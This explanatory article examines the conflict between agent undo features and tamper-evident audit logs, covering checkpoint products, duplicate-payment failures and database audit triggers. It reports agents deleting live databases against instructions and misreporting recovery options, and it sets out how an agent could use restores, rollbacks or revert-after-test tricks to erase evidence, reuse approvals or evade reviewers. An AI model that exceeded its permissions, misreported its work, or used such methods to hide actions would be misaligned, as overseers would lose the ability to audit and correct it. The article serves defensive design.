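# Agent Rollback and Tamper-Evident Audit Trails

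## Why undo and audit trails conflict

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or making payments. Agents make mistakes, and the companies that deploy them want to be able to reverse them. Rollback, or undo, is any operation that returns what an agent has changed to an earlier state. These companies, along with their auditors and regulators, also want an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of who did what that others can check. Rollback and audit trails conflict when an undo also changes the audit trail, because it can erase the record of the mistake.

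### A payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads invoice 4471, for $12,000, from Marlow Paper. It searches the company's supplier list for "Marlow", picks the wrong result and sends the money to Marlow Packaging. Then it marks the invoice as paid.

The model inside an agent only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs it, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. When the model outputs a payment request, the harness contacts the bank. The harness usually also writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the harness wrote that record.

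The files, databases and settings that an agent changes in its task are its working state. Here that means the accounts database, with its list of suppliers and the status of each invoice. The log is the record of what the agent did, and after the mistake it has four entries:

1. 09:02, read invoice 4471 (12,000 dollars, Marlow Paper)
2. 09:03, searched suppliers for "Marlow", selected Marlow Packaging
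3. 09:04, paid 12,000 dollars to Marlow Packaging
4. 09:05, marked invoice 4471 as paid

The agent can mark the invoice as unpaid again and correct the accounts by restoring the older values. It can't undo the bank transfer this way because the transfer has left the company's own systems. The company will have to ask Marlow Packaging for a refund and pay Marlow Paper, in either order.

### Why people want agents to have an undo

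The best-known case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people program by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands against the live database and deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Nothing prevented this because Replit then used a single database for both development and live data.

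The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin got the data back manually, according to Fortune (2025), but a Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) said he did so through Replit's checkpoints (saved copies that a system can return to).

People disagree about why the agent gave the wrong answer. SaaStr described an attempt to conceal the deletion. Replit's spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated", and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it lacked the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Stack had little sympathy for Lemkin and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature. Replit's explanation is simpler, and nothing public rules it out. The practical risk to Lemkin was the same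 either way, since he could have lost the data if he had believed the agent. He recovered it with the undo, which the agent's account of the damage had not helped him find.

Replit afterwards separated the two databases and gave the agent access to the documentation on restoring them. More broadly, Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems for voiding or reversing agents' actions. A bank could reverse the payments of an agent that malfunctions or is hijacked. The administrators of a messaging channel could retract a malicious message before it spreads from one agent to the next. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if one agent is found to have manipulated the other. The paper also warns of moral hazard, because developers may work less hard to prevent mistakes, and users may watch their agents less closely,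 if actions are easy to undo. It leaves the question of how people could abuse rollbacks to future research.

So far, few agents can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. In the vast majority of them, an agent that acts on a record and later finds it to be false has no bounded list of decisions to repair.

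### What an audit trail is for

*Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives reasons for keeping a record that apply to AI agents with little change. One is attribution. A useful entry gives the time, the user, the command and the result, and preferably the command's options. In NIST's example, knowing that a user tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that the user issued a delete command. In the Marlow case, entry 2 shows an accountant that the agent chose the wrong supplier. Without it, the accountant might as easily suspect that a clerk typed in the wrong bank details.

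The company also needs the trail to ask for its money back, because entry 3 records the payee, the amount and the time. Someone can also use the trail to see that a one-word search returned two suppliers, fix the search, and look for other invoices that went astray in the same way. The trail is also a deterrent. NIST reasoned that users are less likely to get around the rules if they know that a log records their actions. This still holds for the people who instruct and maintain the agent, but it is unclear how far it holds for a model, because an employer cannot discipline a model as it would a clerk.

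Undo and audit trails draw on much the same information. NIST suggests recording "before" and "after" versions of important records, and notes that such a trail can help rebuild a damaged file. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks should run through fixed scripts that write both an audit trail and an "undo file" describing the original state. *Always-On Agents* makes the stronger claim that a system cannot offer rollback, even in principle, unless it records what each action affected at the time of the action. An engineer building an undo therefore has good reason to keep the history close to the data, where the undo can read it but can also overwrite it.

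### What can go wrong with a log

A tamper-evident log can still be altered, unlike a tamper-proof one, but anyone who checks it can tell, as with a paper seal over the lid of a jar. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed for the case where the machine that keeps the log is itself untrustworthy. They thought it impractical to stop such a machine from destroying or altering its records, so they aimed to detect tampering instead. Detection works only if somebody checks the log, and an overseer (whoever is responsible for learning what the agent did and acting on it) who discovers tampering does not get the missing entries back.

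Few approaches meet even this modest goal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed provided tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

A log's trustworthiness depends on at least three properties, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Integrity means nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. If a clerk with database access changes "Marlow Packaging" to "Marlow Paper" in entry 3, every action still has its entry and the log is still the current one, but it now shows a correct payment that never took place.

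Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry. If the harness crashes just after it sends the payment and before it writes entry 3, the log will show a search and a status change with no payment between them, even though nobody has altered it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a similar example, constructed for teaching. A firm's agent log carries a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, and checking the signature again will not show which happened.

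Freshness means that the log an auditor receives is the latest version. Suppose the auditor asks for the log in the afternoon and receives a backup from 09:03. The backup holds entries 1 and 2, both genuine, and was complete at 09:03, but it doesn't include a payment made at 09:04.

### The problem stated exactly

Write S for the working state and L for the log, with a subscript for the step, so that S₄ and L₄ are the state and the log after the fourth entry. An undo should be free to set the state back:

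S₅ = S₂

The log should only ever grow. Each version must be a prefix of the next, meaning that the next version begins with everything in the old one, in the same order, and may then add to it:

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ followed by zero or more new entries

In the Marlow case, S₂ is the accounts database before the agent marked the invoice as paid. A proper undo returns the database to that state, while L₅ still begins with the same four entries, including the wrong payment. An improper undo rolls back the log along with the database, so L₅ equals L₂ and has two entries, even though Marlow Packaging still has the 12,000 dollars. This breaks the rule, because a four-entry log cannot be a prefix of a two-entry log.

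*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves the prefix property for agent programs written in its own framework. The log gains exactly one entry each time the framework rules on a proposed action, and no other program step changes the log. The proof covers only the program's own steps, so it does not cover restoring the disk that holds the log.

The prefix rule doesn't ensure that a log is complete, since a log that stays empty forever satisfies it. The rule also compares one version with another, so somebody has to remember the longer version. Taken alone, the two-entry log looks like any other short log. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this danger for systems in which agents hand budgets to one another. It explains that cryptographic links between entries reveal a deletion to someone who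 holds a trusted reference point, but a compromised store could roll back the state and its local log together.

An undo can break the rule in two cases. The first is when the accounts and the log share a storage system. If the log is a table in the accounts database, restoring the database to 09:03 also restores the log to 09:03. The second is when they are stored separately but one permission covers both, so anyone allowed to restore the accounts can also delete or replace the log.

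Replit's product shows how naturally the first arrangement comes about. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a single rollback that returns the project's files, the conversation with the agent and, if the user chooses, the development database to the same earlier moment. This is convenient for a programmer who wants to start again from a clean point, but the conversation is also a record of what the user asked for and what the agent reported doing. For small users, it may be the only record they can easily get to. The guide that The Stack quoted in July 2025 described the same behaviour, so such a rollback would have returned Lemkin's conversation to a point before the agent admitted the deletion. It would not have affected his screenshots on X. Users can roll forward again and administrators have a history of rollbacks, which lessens the problem. Replit states in its later documentation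 that a checkpoint rollback never changes the live database.

### Who might want entries to disappear

AI safety researchers worry most about misaligned agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such an agent could make an improper payment and then call its own undo to restore the database, including the log. In tests, researchers have caught agents hiding their actions, and Lemkin complained shortly before the deletion that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

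An attacker can hijack an agent that has no bad aims through the text it reads from strangers. An invoice, for example, can contain hidden instructions that the model follows. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has the permissions. Chan and colleagues give hijacking as a reason to build an undo, but it is equally a reason to limit what the undo can change. NIST warned in 1997 that intruders may "cover their tracks" by modifying audit records.

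An employee might also misuse rollback. Someone in the accounts department might have the agent pay a friend's firm, then ask it to roll back the morning's work. If any record survives, it names the agent as the one that acted. Crosby and Wallach describe such insiders, who have high-level access and can subvert the logging system.

The operator, the company that runs the agent, may also have something to hide from a regulator, a customer or a court. It is the hardest of these parties to guard against because it controls the harness, the storage and usually the signing keys. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which writes and may sign its own records. A record held by someone else might guard against a dishonest operator, but restricting the agent's permissions does not, because the operator sets them.

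Evidence can also be lost when nobody is trying to hide it. If a manager tells the payments agent to restore the accounts to their 09:03 state, and the log is in the same database, an honest and obedient agent will erase the record of the payment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The same call deleted the backups, which were stored on the same volume (a virtual disk). The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that its dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to reverse such a deletion while its programming interface allowed none, and that both now allow 48 hours. An audit log on that volume would have been deleted too, and an overseer who found the gap later could not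 have told from the gap alone whether it was an accident.

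## How agents undo actions, and what an undo cannot reach

The payments agent could correct the accounts by itself, but it needed Marlow Packaging's help to get the money back. Engineers can undo an action in four ways, which differ in what the system must save beforehand and what stays changed afterwards. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had already reversed an agent's action, though Kore.ai, which commissioned the survey, sells agent software.

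### Four kinds of undo

The simplest way to undo an action is to stop it before it takes effect. Databases do this with transactions, which keep a group of changes provisional until the program commits them, making them permanent. If the program aborts instead, the database discards them. A harness can handle payments the same way, by queuing each one until a clerk approves it. If the clerk notices the name Marlow Packaging in time, deleting the request is enough, because nothing has changed in the accounts or at the bank. The system has to save only the pending change. This delays each payment, and it works only for actions the harness holds back. If the agent calls the bank in the middle of a database transaction, aborting that transaction cancels the changes to the accounts but not the transfer.

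A checkpoint is a copy of some chosen state, such as a folder or a whole database, that the system can later write over the current version to undo an agent's actions. Restoring it doesn't require knowing what the agent did in between, which suits agents because their actions are hard to predict. But a restore reverses every change made to that state since the copy, including other people's work. If a clerk entered a new invoice at 09:06, returning the accounts to 09:03 deletes it. Anything outside the checkpoint stays as it is.

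An exact inverse reverses one action and leaves the rest alone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define it by the condition

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

which means that carrying out action a and then its inverse has the same effect as doing nothing. Marking invoice 4471 as unpaid is the inverse of marking it as paid, and the clerk's new invoice survives. The system has to save a note of each action and whatever its inverse needs. That can be very little, since deleting a new file reverses its creation, or a lot, since recreating a deleted file takes a copy of its contents. An inverse doesn't reach anyone who used the wrong value in the meantime. If a manager printed a report at 09:10 that counted the invoice as paid, the report is still wrong after the undo.

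STRATUS, a system for repairing failures in cloud services that Chen and colleagues described in 2025, keeps such inverses on a stack, a list from which the newest item comes off first. Each time its repair agent changes the service, STRATUS adds the matching undo operation to the stack. If the attempt leaves the service worse than before, an undo agent runs the operations on the stack, and the repair agent then tries something else. The order matters because later changes often depend on earlier ones. An agent that made a folder and then put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder. The method depends on the inverses being correct, and it assumes that nobody else changes the same resources during the attempt.

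Some actions have no inverse, and there the system can only take a new action that offsets the old one. This idea comes from *Sagas* (1987), in which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered database transactions that run for so long that other users can't wait for them to finish. They split such a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits on its own, and gave each step a compensating step C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two histories. Either the whole job runs,

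T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

or it stops after some step j and compensates backwards:

T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁

A payment could have three steps: reserve $12,000 in the budget, send the transfer to Marlow Packaging, and mark the invoice as paid. If the last step fails, the system asks for a refund and then releases the reservation. To do this, it must have saved the payee, the amount and the bank's reference. The refund restores the balance, but the bank statement now shows two transfers, the bank may keep a fee, and Marlow Packaging knows that the company buys from a rival. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that other users might see a step's result and act on it before the system compensated for that step. The compensation can also fail, for instance if Marlow Packaging won't return the money. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng described in 2025, applies the saga pattern to groups of agents that plan together, and uses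 separate agents to check their results.

Zhai and colleagues classify an agent's actions by how fully they can be undone. Actions that only read, such as opening an invoice, need no undo. (The paper calls these "idempotent", though the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have only an approximate remedy, such as cancelling an airline ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no practical remedy. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. An action's class can depend on the circumstances as well as the tool. For example, the transfer to Marlow Packaging is compensable if the firm is honest, but irreversible if the firm is a front for a fraudster who has emptied the account.

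The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either only read or have an exact inverse. The payments agent can read invoices, search suppliers, change an invoice's status and send payments. All but the last qualify, so its ratio is 3/4. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much is at stake. Adding ten read-only tools would raise it to 13/14, but payments would be no easier to recover.

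Once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action, better planning can't make that action easier to reverse, but it can keep the agent from undoing more than it must. Suppose an agent arranging a trip books a hotel at step 4 and a flight at step 7, and at step 10 the user asks for a later flight that still fits the hotel booking. The flight is the earliest booking that conflicts with the new request, so the agent should go back to step 6, just before it booked the flight. Stopping later would leave the conflict in place, and going back further would waste work and might mean cancelling the hotel as well. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, Zhai and colleagues found that this rule matched the quality of starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

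*Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, classified 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any rollback. The 27 includes three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. According to the survey, 27 is almost certainly too high a count for the last of these, which the payments agent lacked.

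### Rewind in current products

Coding agents mostly undo actions by restoring checkpoints. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a checkpoint at every prompt, and a user can type "/rewind" to restore the files, the conversation or both to an earlier prompt. Checkpoints track only the files that the agent changed with its own editing tools, so a rewind normally won't bring back a file that the agent deleted with a shell command. It also misses most edits by subagents, which handle parts of the main agent's work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that nobody can take back sent messages, browser actions or code already pushed to a shared repository.

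Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps local snapshots of the agent's changes but doesn't track manual edits. Amazon's coding tool Kiro ignores changes made by shell commands, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. If a user edits a file by hand after the agent has changed it, restoring a Kiro checkpoint can also erase the user's edits.

LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) are frameworks for building agents. LangGraph saves a workflow's state as a checkpoint after each step. When a user resumes from an old checkpoint, the steps before it keep their saved results and the steps after it run again. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, warns that this repeats requests to outside services, so a replay can send a second payment. ADK lets a developer undo a request and all those that followed it. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this restores the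 session's data but not data the application keeps for one user or for all users, and developers must repair external systems themselves. ADK also updates the state, the files and the log in separate operations, so Google advises against rewinding an active session.

For an overseer, the most important difference between these products is what happens to the steps that somebody has rewound.

| Product | What a rewind restores | What it leaves as it is | Rewound steps in the stored history |
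|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most subagent edits | Not documented for a rewind; a separate "branch" command keeps the original |
| Cursor | The agent's file changes | Manual edits | Not documented |
| Kiro | Files changed with its built-in tools, and the conversation | Changes by shell commands and external tools | Discards later chat; a fork keeps the original |
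| LangChain's LangGraph | The saved state of the workflow | Everything outside the framework | Keeps them and adds a new branch |
| ADK | Data and files of the session | Data shared across sessions, external systems | Keeps them and adds the rewind itself |
| Replit | Files, conversation and, on request, the development database | The live database | Users can roll forward to them |

ADK comes closest to what an auditor would want. It logs the rewind as a separate request and keeps the cancelled requests where an overseer can read them, but stops sending them to the model. Kiro instead removes the later messages from the conversation, though its documentation doesn't make clear whether it deletes the stored copy or only hides the messages from the model.

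Anthropic promises that when a user summarises part of a Claude Code conversation, the original messages stay in the transcript, but it makes no such promise about a rewind. The transcript is a file on the user's own computer. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period and has a command that purges them sooner. Cursor's documentation covers only its file snapshots. According to a reply in the user forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*, deleting a chat also deletes its checkpoints. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor documents whether a rewind erases messages, so a company that relies on these conversations as an audit trail has to test what a rewind does to them, and test again after updates.

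### What a restored agent does not know

A restore changes only the company's own disks. It can't undo an email, which reaches the recipient's server within seconds, or a payment recorded in a bank's ledger. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to a long-known problem in distributed systems called output commit. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it should make sure it will never have to roll back to a point before it was sent, but agent harnesses rarely check this.

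The result of a restore is a mixture of two times. Write A for the agent's own state and W for the outside world, with minutes past nine as subscripts. If the harness restores the 09:03 checkpoint at 09:06, the agent continues from

(A₃, W₆)

At 09:03 the agent had chosen a supplier but had not yet paid. By 09:06 it had paid Marlow Packaging. Restoring the agent to its 09:03 state leaves that payment in place, a combination that no uninterrupted run could have produced. Nothing in the agent's context indicates a problem, so its natural next step is to pay again.

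If a manager asks the restored agent whether it has paid invoice 4471, it will probably say no. This is false but not a lie, because the restore removed every record of the payment that the agent can consult. An overseer therefore can't treat the answer as a sign of deception or as evidence that no payment took place. A misaligned agent that can trigger its own rewind could use this to hide a forbidden action. An investigator who questions it afterwards may find no inconsistencies in its story, because it no longer has any record of the action.

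The opposite mismatch occurs when a user restores files but not the conversation. Claude Code's developer kit works this way, so the conversation can still refer to code that is no longer in the files. This mismatch is easier to fix because the agent can reread the files, whereas it can check a bank's ledger only if it has a tool for that.

### Duplicate payments and spent approvals

Banks and payment companies routinely guard against accidental repeats by having the sender attach a unique reference to each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the bank ignores the second request. This works for ordinary programs because they resend the same request when they retry, but a language model composes a new one each time. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that makes up a reference, sends 500 dollars to a man called Bob, and then crashes on a malformed reply from a receipt service that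 Bob controls. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then pays again under a new reference, and the bank accepts it as a new payment. Bob now has 1,000 dollars, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

To test this, they ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank, with a checkpoint just before the payment. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 trials without a restore. Ten trials at one deliberately chosen point can't show how often this happens in practice, but the contrast leaves little doubt that the restore caused the duplicates. The harness could prevent this particular failure by deriving the payment reference from the invoice number instead of letting the model invent one.

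They also collected bug reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks, and found problems with the side effects of tool calls in every one. In Cursor, an undo also reversed the work of unrelated agents, and in ADK, a rewind left external systems out of step with the agent. In the other ten, the main problem was repeated actions. CrewAI users reported emails being sent again, users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges, and a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps run twice and called the problem hard to fix. None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The evidence is mostly user complaints, between one and about eight per framework, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

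A restore can also bring back permissions that an agent has already used. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, a manager issues a single-use approval, and the agent carries out the deletion. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds the approval, with no memory of having used it, and the employee directs it to delete a different customer's data. In the experiment, the second deletion succeeded in 2 of 2 trials when the server checked only that the approval carried a valid signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. An auditor would see a proper approval for the first customer and would have to compare approvals with deletions to notice the second deletion.

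The server's list helps because rewinding the agent doesn't change it. But the list also has to survive restores of the server itself. For example, a bug report for Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys, described a single-use token that reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot.

*ACRFence* proposes a more general defence, a checkpoint guard between the agent and its tools. The guard would log every irreversible action, and after a restore a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If a request matched an earlier one in meaning, the guard would return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail differed, the guard would block the request until somebody explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn the agent about approvals it had already used. Zheng and colleagues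 did not implement or test this design, and they note that the language model could misjudge requests or be manipulated by an attacker.

### Other failures after a correct restore

Duplicate payments are one of five failures that Wu and colleagues describe, all of which can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the restore has no bugs. The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs), restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and checked for each failure.

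| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent remembers that a file passed validation, but the file itself comes back from an old template | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation records a passed test, but the code dates from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has moved on | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
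| The second attempt turns out differently | A random selection of tests catches a defect the first time and misses it the next | 67.7% |
| The restore removes the agent's record of an outside effect | The agent forgets that it obtained an access key and requests another, and the first stays active | 2.3% |

The study used a broad test of relevance to security, counting any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome, so the high figures include many differences that would do no harm in an ordinary office. The 2.3% is probably too low as a guide to business use, because most of the tasks involved local files and simulated environments and few had lasting effects elsewhere, whereas an agent that pays bills has such effects all day.

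Saving more state helps with some of these failures. LangGraph and CrewAI save the state of the workflow but not the files. The agents Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them to a different point from the conversation, because Cline lets the user restore either one alone and Hermes restores the files but takes back only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B, which runs agents in virtual machines, saves the whole machine, including its memory, and showed neither of the first two failures in the table. It still had the others, since even a perfect copy of the machine doesn't include outside systems such as a bank.

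Changing when the harness records an action doesn't close the remaining gap. If the harness records a payment after making it, a crash between the two leaves a payment without a record, and the restored agent pays again. If it records the payment first, a crash leaves a record without a payment, and the supplier never gets the money. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows with payments, messages and other outside effects, and caused a failure between the two operations each time. Recording afterwards went wrong in 90 workflows and recording beforehand in 93. They placed the crash at the worst moment, so these numbers don't predict everyday failure rates, but they show that neither order prevents these errors. The harness needs cooperation from the outside service, such as a bank that recognises a repeated reference or lets the harness look up whether a payment went through.

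### Checking an undo before it takes effect

A harness could also check a proposed restore and refuse it if no safe continuation exists. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. A fork splits the agent's work into alternative branches, and a merge rejoins branches.

In their example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school approves one purchase, and the agent chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. Then it restores the checkpoint to see what supplier L would have offered, and asks to merge the L branch into its current work. The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment. A harness that checked only this workspace might request the school's approval again, or pay L for a second laptop.

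The algorithm works from an execution record that a restore doesn't change. Write r for the budget reservation, a for the approval, p with a subscript for a payment, and s for the shipment. The school's policy allows two complete sequences,

r a p_L s and r a p_R s

along with any beginning of either. When the record reads r a, the harness can safely let the agent fork into an L branch and an R branch, because both still have a way to finish. After the agent has authorised the payment to R, the record reads r a p_R. A payment to L would make it r a p_R p_L, which is not the beginning of either allowed sequence, so the harness has to refuse it no matter what the workspace looks like. If the restored branch asks for approval, the harness recognises the request as the one the school has already granted and reuses the answer.

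In general, the algorithm lists every way the task could still finish within the policy, then removes any that could make a required result impossible to reach. The harness may allow any that remain, but no others. If none remain, it rejects the restore, fork or merge and produces a proof that others can check.

The removal step matters because two plans can each be safe even when a harness can't keep both available. Suppose the normal plan for releasing software is approval and then deployment, and the emergency plan is deployment and then a report. A harness that must keep both available can't permit deployment as the first step, because the normal plan could then finish only with an approval that came too late. It also can't forbid deploying first, because that would rule out the emergency plan. The algorithm therefore rejects a workflow that requires both plans, although the workflow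 would have passed if each plan were checked separately.

All of this depends on a record that the agent cannot modify. The agent requests the restore, and it could omit the payment to R from its account of what happened, either to get a second laptop paid for or because the restore erased its memory of the payment. The harness can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't need to if it keeps its own record. That record must also contain more than a list of actions. If the restored branch contains a call to "approve purchase 42", the harness must determine whether it is the old approval or a request for a new one, and it can't do so from the wording of the call. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite answers if those items are linked differently.

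They checked the core of the algorithm with the proof assistant Lean and ran 19 tests on the program. The guarantee has conditions that many deployments don't meet. Somebody has to write down the task's permitted sequences and required results in advance, which is feasible for buying a laptop but much harder for "fix the bugs in this program". Every action has to pass through the harness, and the agent must not be able to reach the record by any other route, including by restoring the disk that holds it. The record shows only what the harness authorised, so the school can't use it to check whether supplier R received the money.

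## How an undo can destroy evidence

An undo can destroy evidence by rolling back the log along with the data, by removing every difference a reviewer would look for, or by deleting history as part of normal operation. All three can happen even when nobody intends to hide anything.

### When the log is inside what gets restored

Databases provide the smallest example. Many companies audit their accounts with a trigger, a short program that the database runs whenever somebody changes a certain table. Suppose the company with the payments agent has a trigger on its supplier table. When anyone changes a supplier's bank details, the trigger adds a row to an audit table with the time, the user, and the old and new account numbers.

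The trigger runs inside the transaction that makes the change. Suppose the agent starts a transaction and changes Marlow Paper's account number from one ending in 118 to one ending in 902. The agent can then end the transaction with COMMIT or abort it with ROLLBACK.

| Moment | Marlow Paper's account number | Audit rows for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | Ends in 118 | 0 |
| After the change, with the transaction still open | Ends in 902 | 1 |
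| After COMMIT | Ends in 902 | 1 |
| After ROLLBACK instead | Ends in 118 | 0 |

ROLLBACK removes the audit row and restores the account number because the database treats both changes as provisional parts of one transaction. An agent without permission to delete from the audit table can still remove the row this way.

The company often wants this, because an audit row for a change that never took effect could mislead people. Sharing a transaction also ensures that no change can become permanent without its audit row. But evidence can be lost if the agent acts outside the database before rolling back. While the account number ends in 902, the agent can generate a payment file from the list of suppliers, send it to the bank and then roll back. The bank pays the account ending in 902, but neither table shows that the number ever changed. A specialist might still find the change in the database's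 internal recovery files, if the database hasn't overwritten them. An agent can also learn from a transaction that it abandons. For example, it could find a payment limit by entering larger and larger payments until a rule in the database rejects one, and then roll back.

The standard remedy is to write the log entry in a separate transaction. Oracle's *Autonomous Transactions* explains that Oracle's database pauses the main transaction while an autonomous transaction runs and commits. Rolling back the main transaction afterwards doesn't affect what the autonomous one wrote. In the manual's example, a trigger uses an autonomous transaction to log salary changes. One raise is committed and another is rolled back, and the log keeps a row for each.

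However, the two rows look alike because the log in the example has columns for the employee, the date and the old and new salaries, but none for whether the raise went through. An auditor who read only the log would think that employee 116 now earns 3,045. With the separate transaction, the log includes every attempted change, so the company also needs to record outcomes.

One way to keep evidence of a rolled-back change is to have a trigger write two log entries with the same reference number, "attempted" in an autonomous transaction and "completed" in the main one. If the main transaction commits, both entries survive, and if it rolls back, only "attempted" does. An "attempted" entry without a matching "completed" one can also mean that the transaction is still running or that the database crashed, so an auditor can't assume that the agent chose to roll back. The log also needs its own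 table, because if the autonomous transaction needs a resource that the main one has locked, neither can proceed, and Oracle's database discards the log entry unless the program handles the error.

Oracle's database also has built-in auditing, which doesn't depend on triggers that the company writes. In an older manual, Oracle states that an audit record stays committed even when the user's transaction rolls back. According to Oracle's *Introduction to Auditing*, the current audit table accepts only new rows, and a direct attempt to change or delete a row fails and creates its own audit record. Administrators with a special role can still purge old records through a separate tool. The audit table is also part of the database it audits, so restoring the whole database to an earlier time reverts the audit records too. Moving the table to a separate storage area, as Oracle recommends, doesn't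 prevent this because that area belongs to the same database.

Moving the log out of the database doesn't protect it if somebody restores something larger, such as the whole machine the database runs on. On Unix systems, Oracle's database can copy parts of each audit record to the operating system's log, which isn't affected by restoring the database. But many databases run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is usually a file on a real one, and the operating system's log is normally on that same virtual disk. Restoring a snapshot of the machine, which is a saved copy of the disk and sometimes the contents of memory, then rolls back the log along with the database.

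Suppose the payments agent, its harness and the accounts database run in one virtual machine. An administrator takes a snapshot at 09:03, the agent pays Marlow Packaging at 09:04, and the administrator restores the snapshot at 09:06. The accounts, the database's audit table, the operating system's log and the harness's record of the run all return to their state at 09:03. An auditor who compares them will find that they agree, because they all come from the same moment.

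The restored machine has no entry for the restore either, because the software that manages virtual machines performed it from outside the machine. Once the machine corrects its clock, its logs skip from 09:03 to 09:06, as though it had been idle for three minutes. The remaining evidence is in the bank's ledger and in the management software's own log, if it keeps one.

Wu and colleagues found that saving the whole machine keeps files and conversation consistent with each other. But the checkpoint also includes every log on the machine, so restoring it erases any log entries written there since. The company can use full checkpoints without losing those entries if it sends each one to another machine as soon as it is written.

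### When reviewers compare only the start and the end

Overseers often check an agent's work by comparing the state before the task with the state after it. A programmer reads the differences between the old and new files, and an accountant compares Monday's balances with Friday's. If the agent takes an action and then reverses it exactly, the working state goes through

S₀ → S₁ → S₂, with S₂ = S₀

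and the comparison shows nothing, whatever happened during S₁. For example, an agent could give itself access to the payroll, read everyone's salary and remove the access again. The permissions are the same as before, but the agent now knows the salaries. A coding agent could loosen a test that its program fails, run the test, save the report of a pass and put the original test back. The reviewer would see an unchanged test and a real report that the program passed.

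More frequent comparisons make this harder, but they don't prevent it if the schedule is predictable. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, relied on knowing when each check would come. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, he began hiding unauthorised bets in 2005. By January 2008, he had bet €49 billion on a rise in European share indexes, although his whole desk was limited to a net exposure of €125 million. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion that his hidden bets had earned in 2007.

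Kerviel hid each real bet by entering a fictitious trade in the opposite direction. If he had bought €1 billion of index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index), a fictitious sale of €1 billion made his exposure look like zero, because the bank's risk system added the two together. But a fictitious trade couldn't stay in the system for long, because another department would eventually ask the other party to confirm it or try to settle it.

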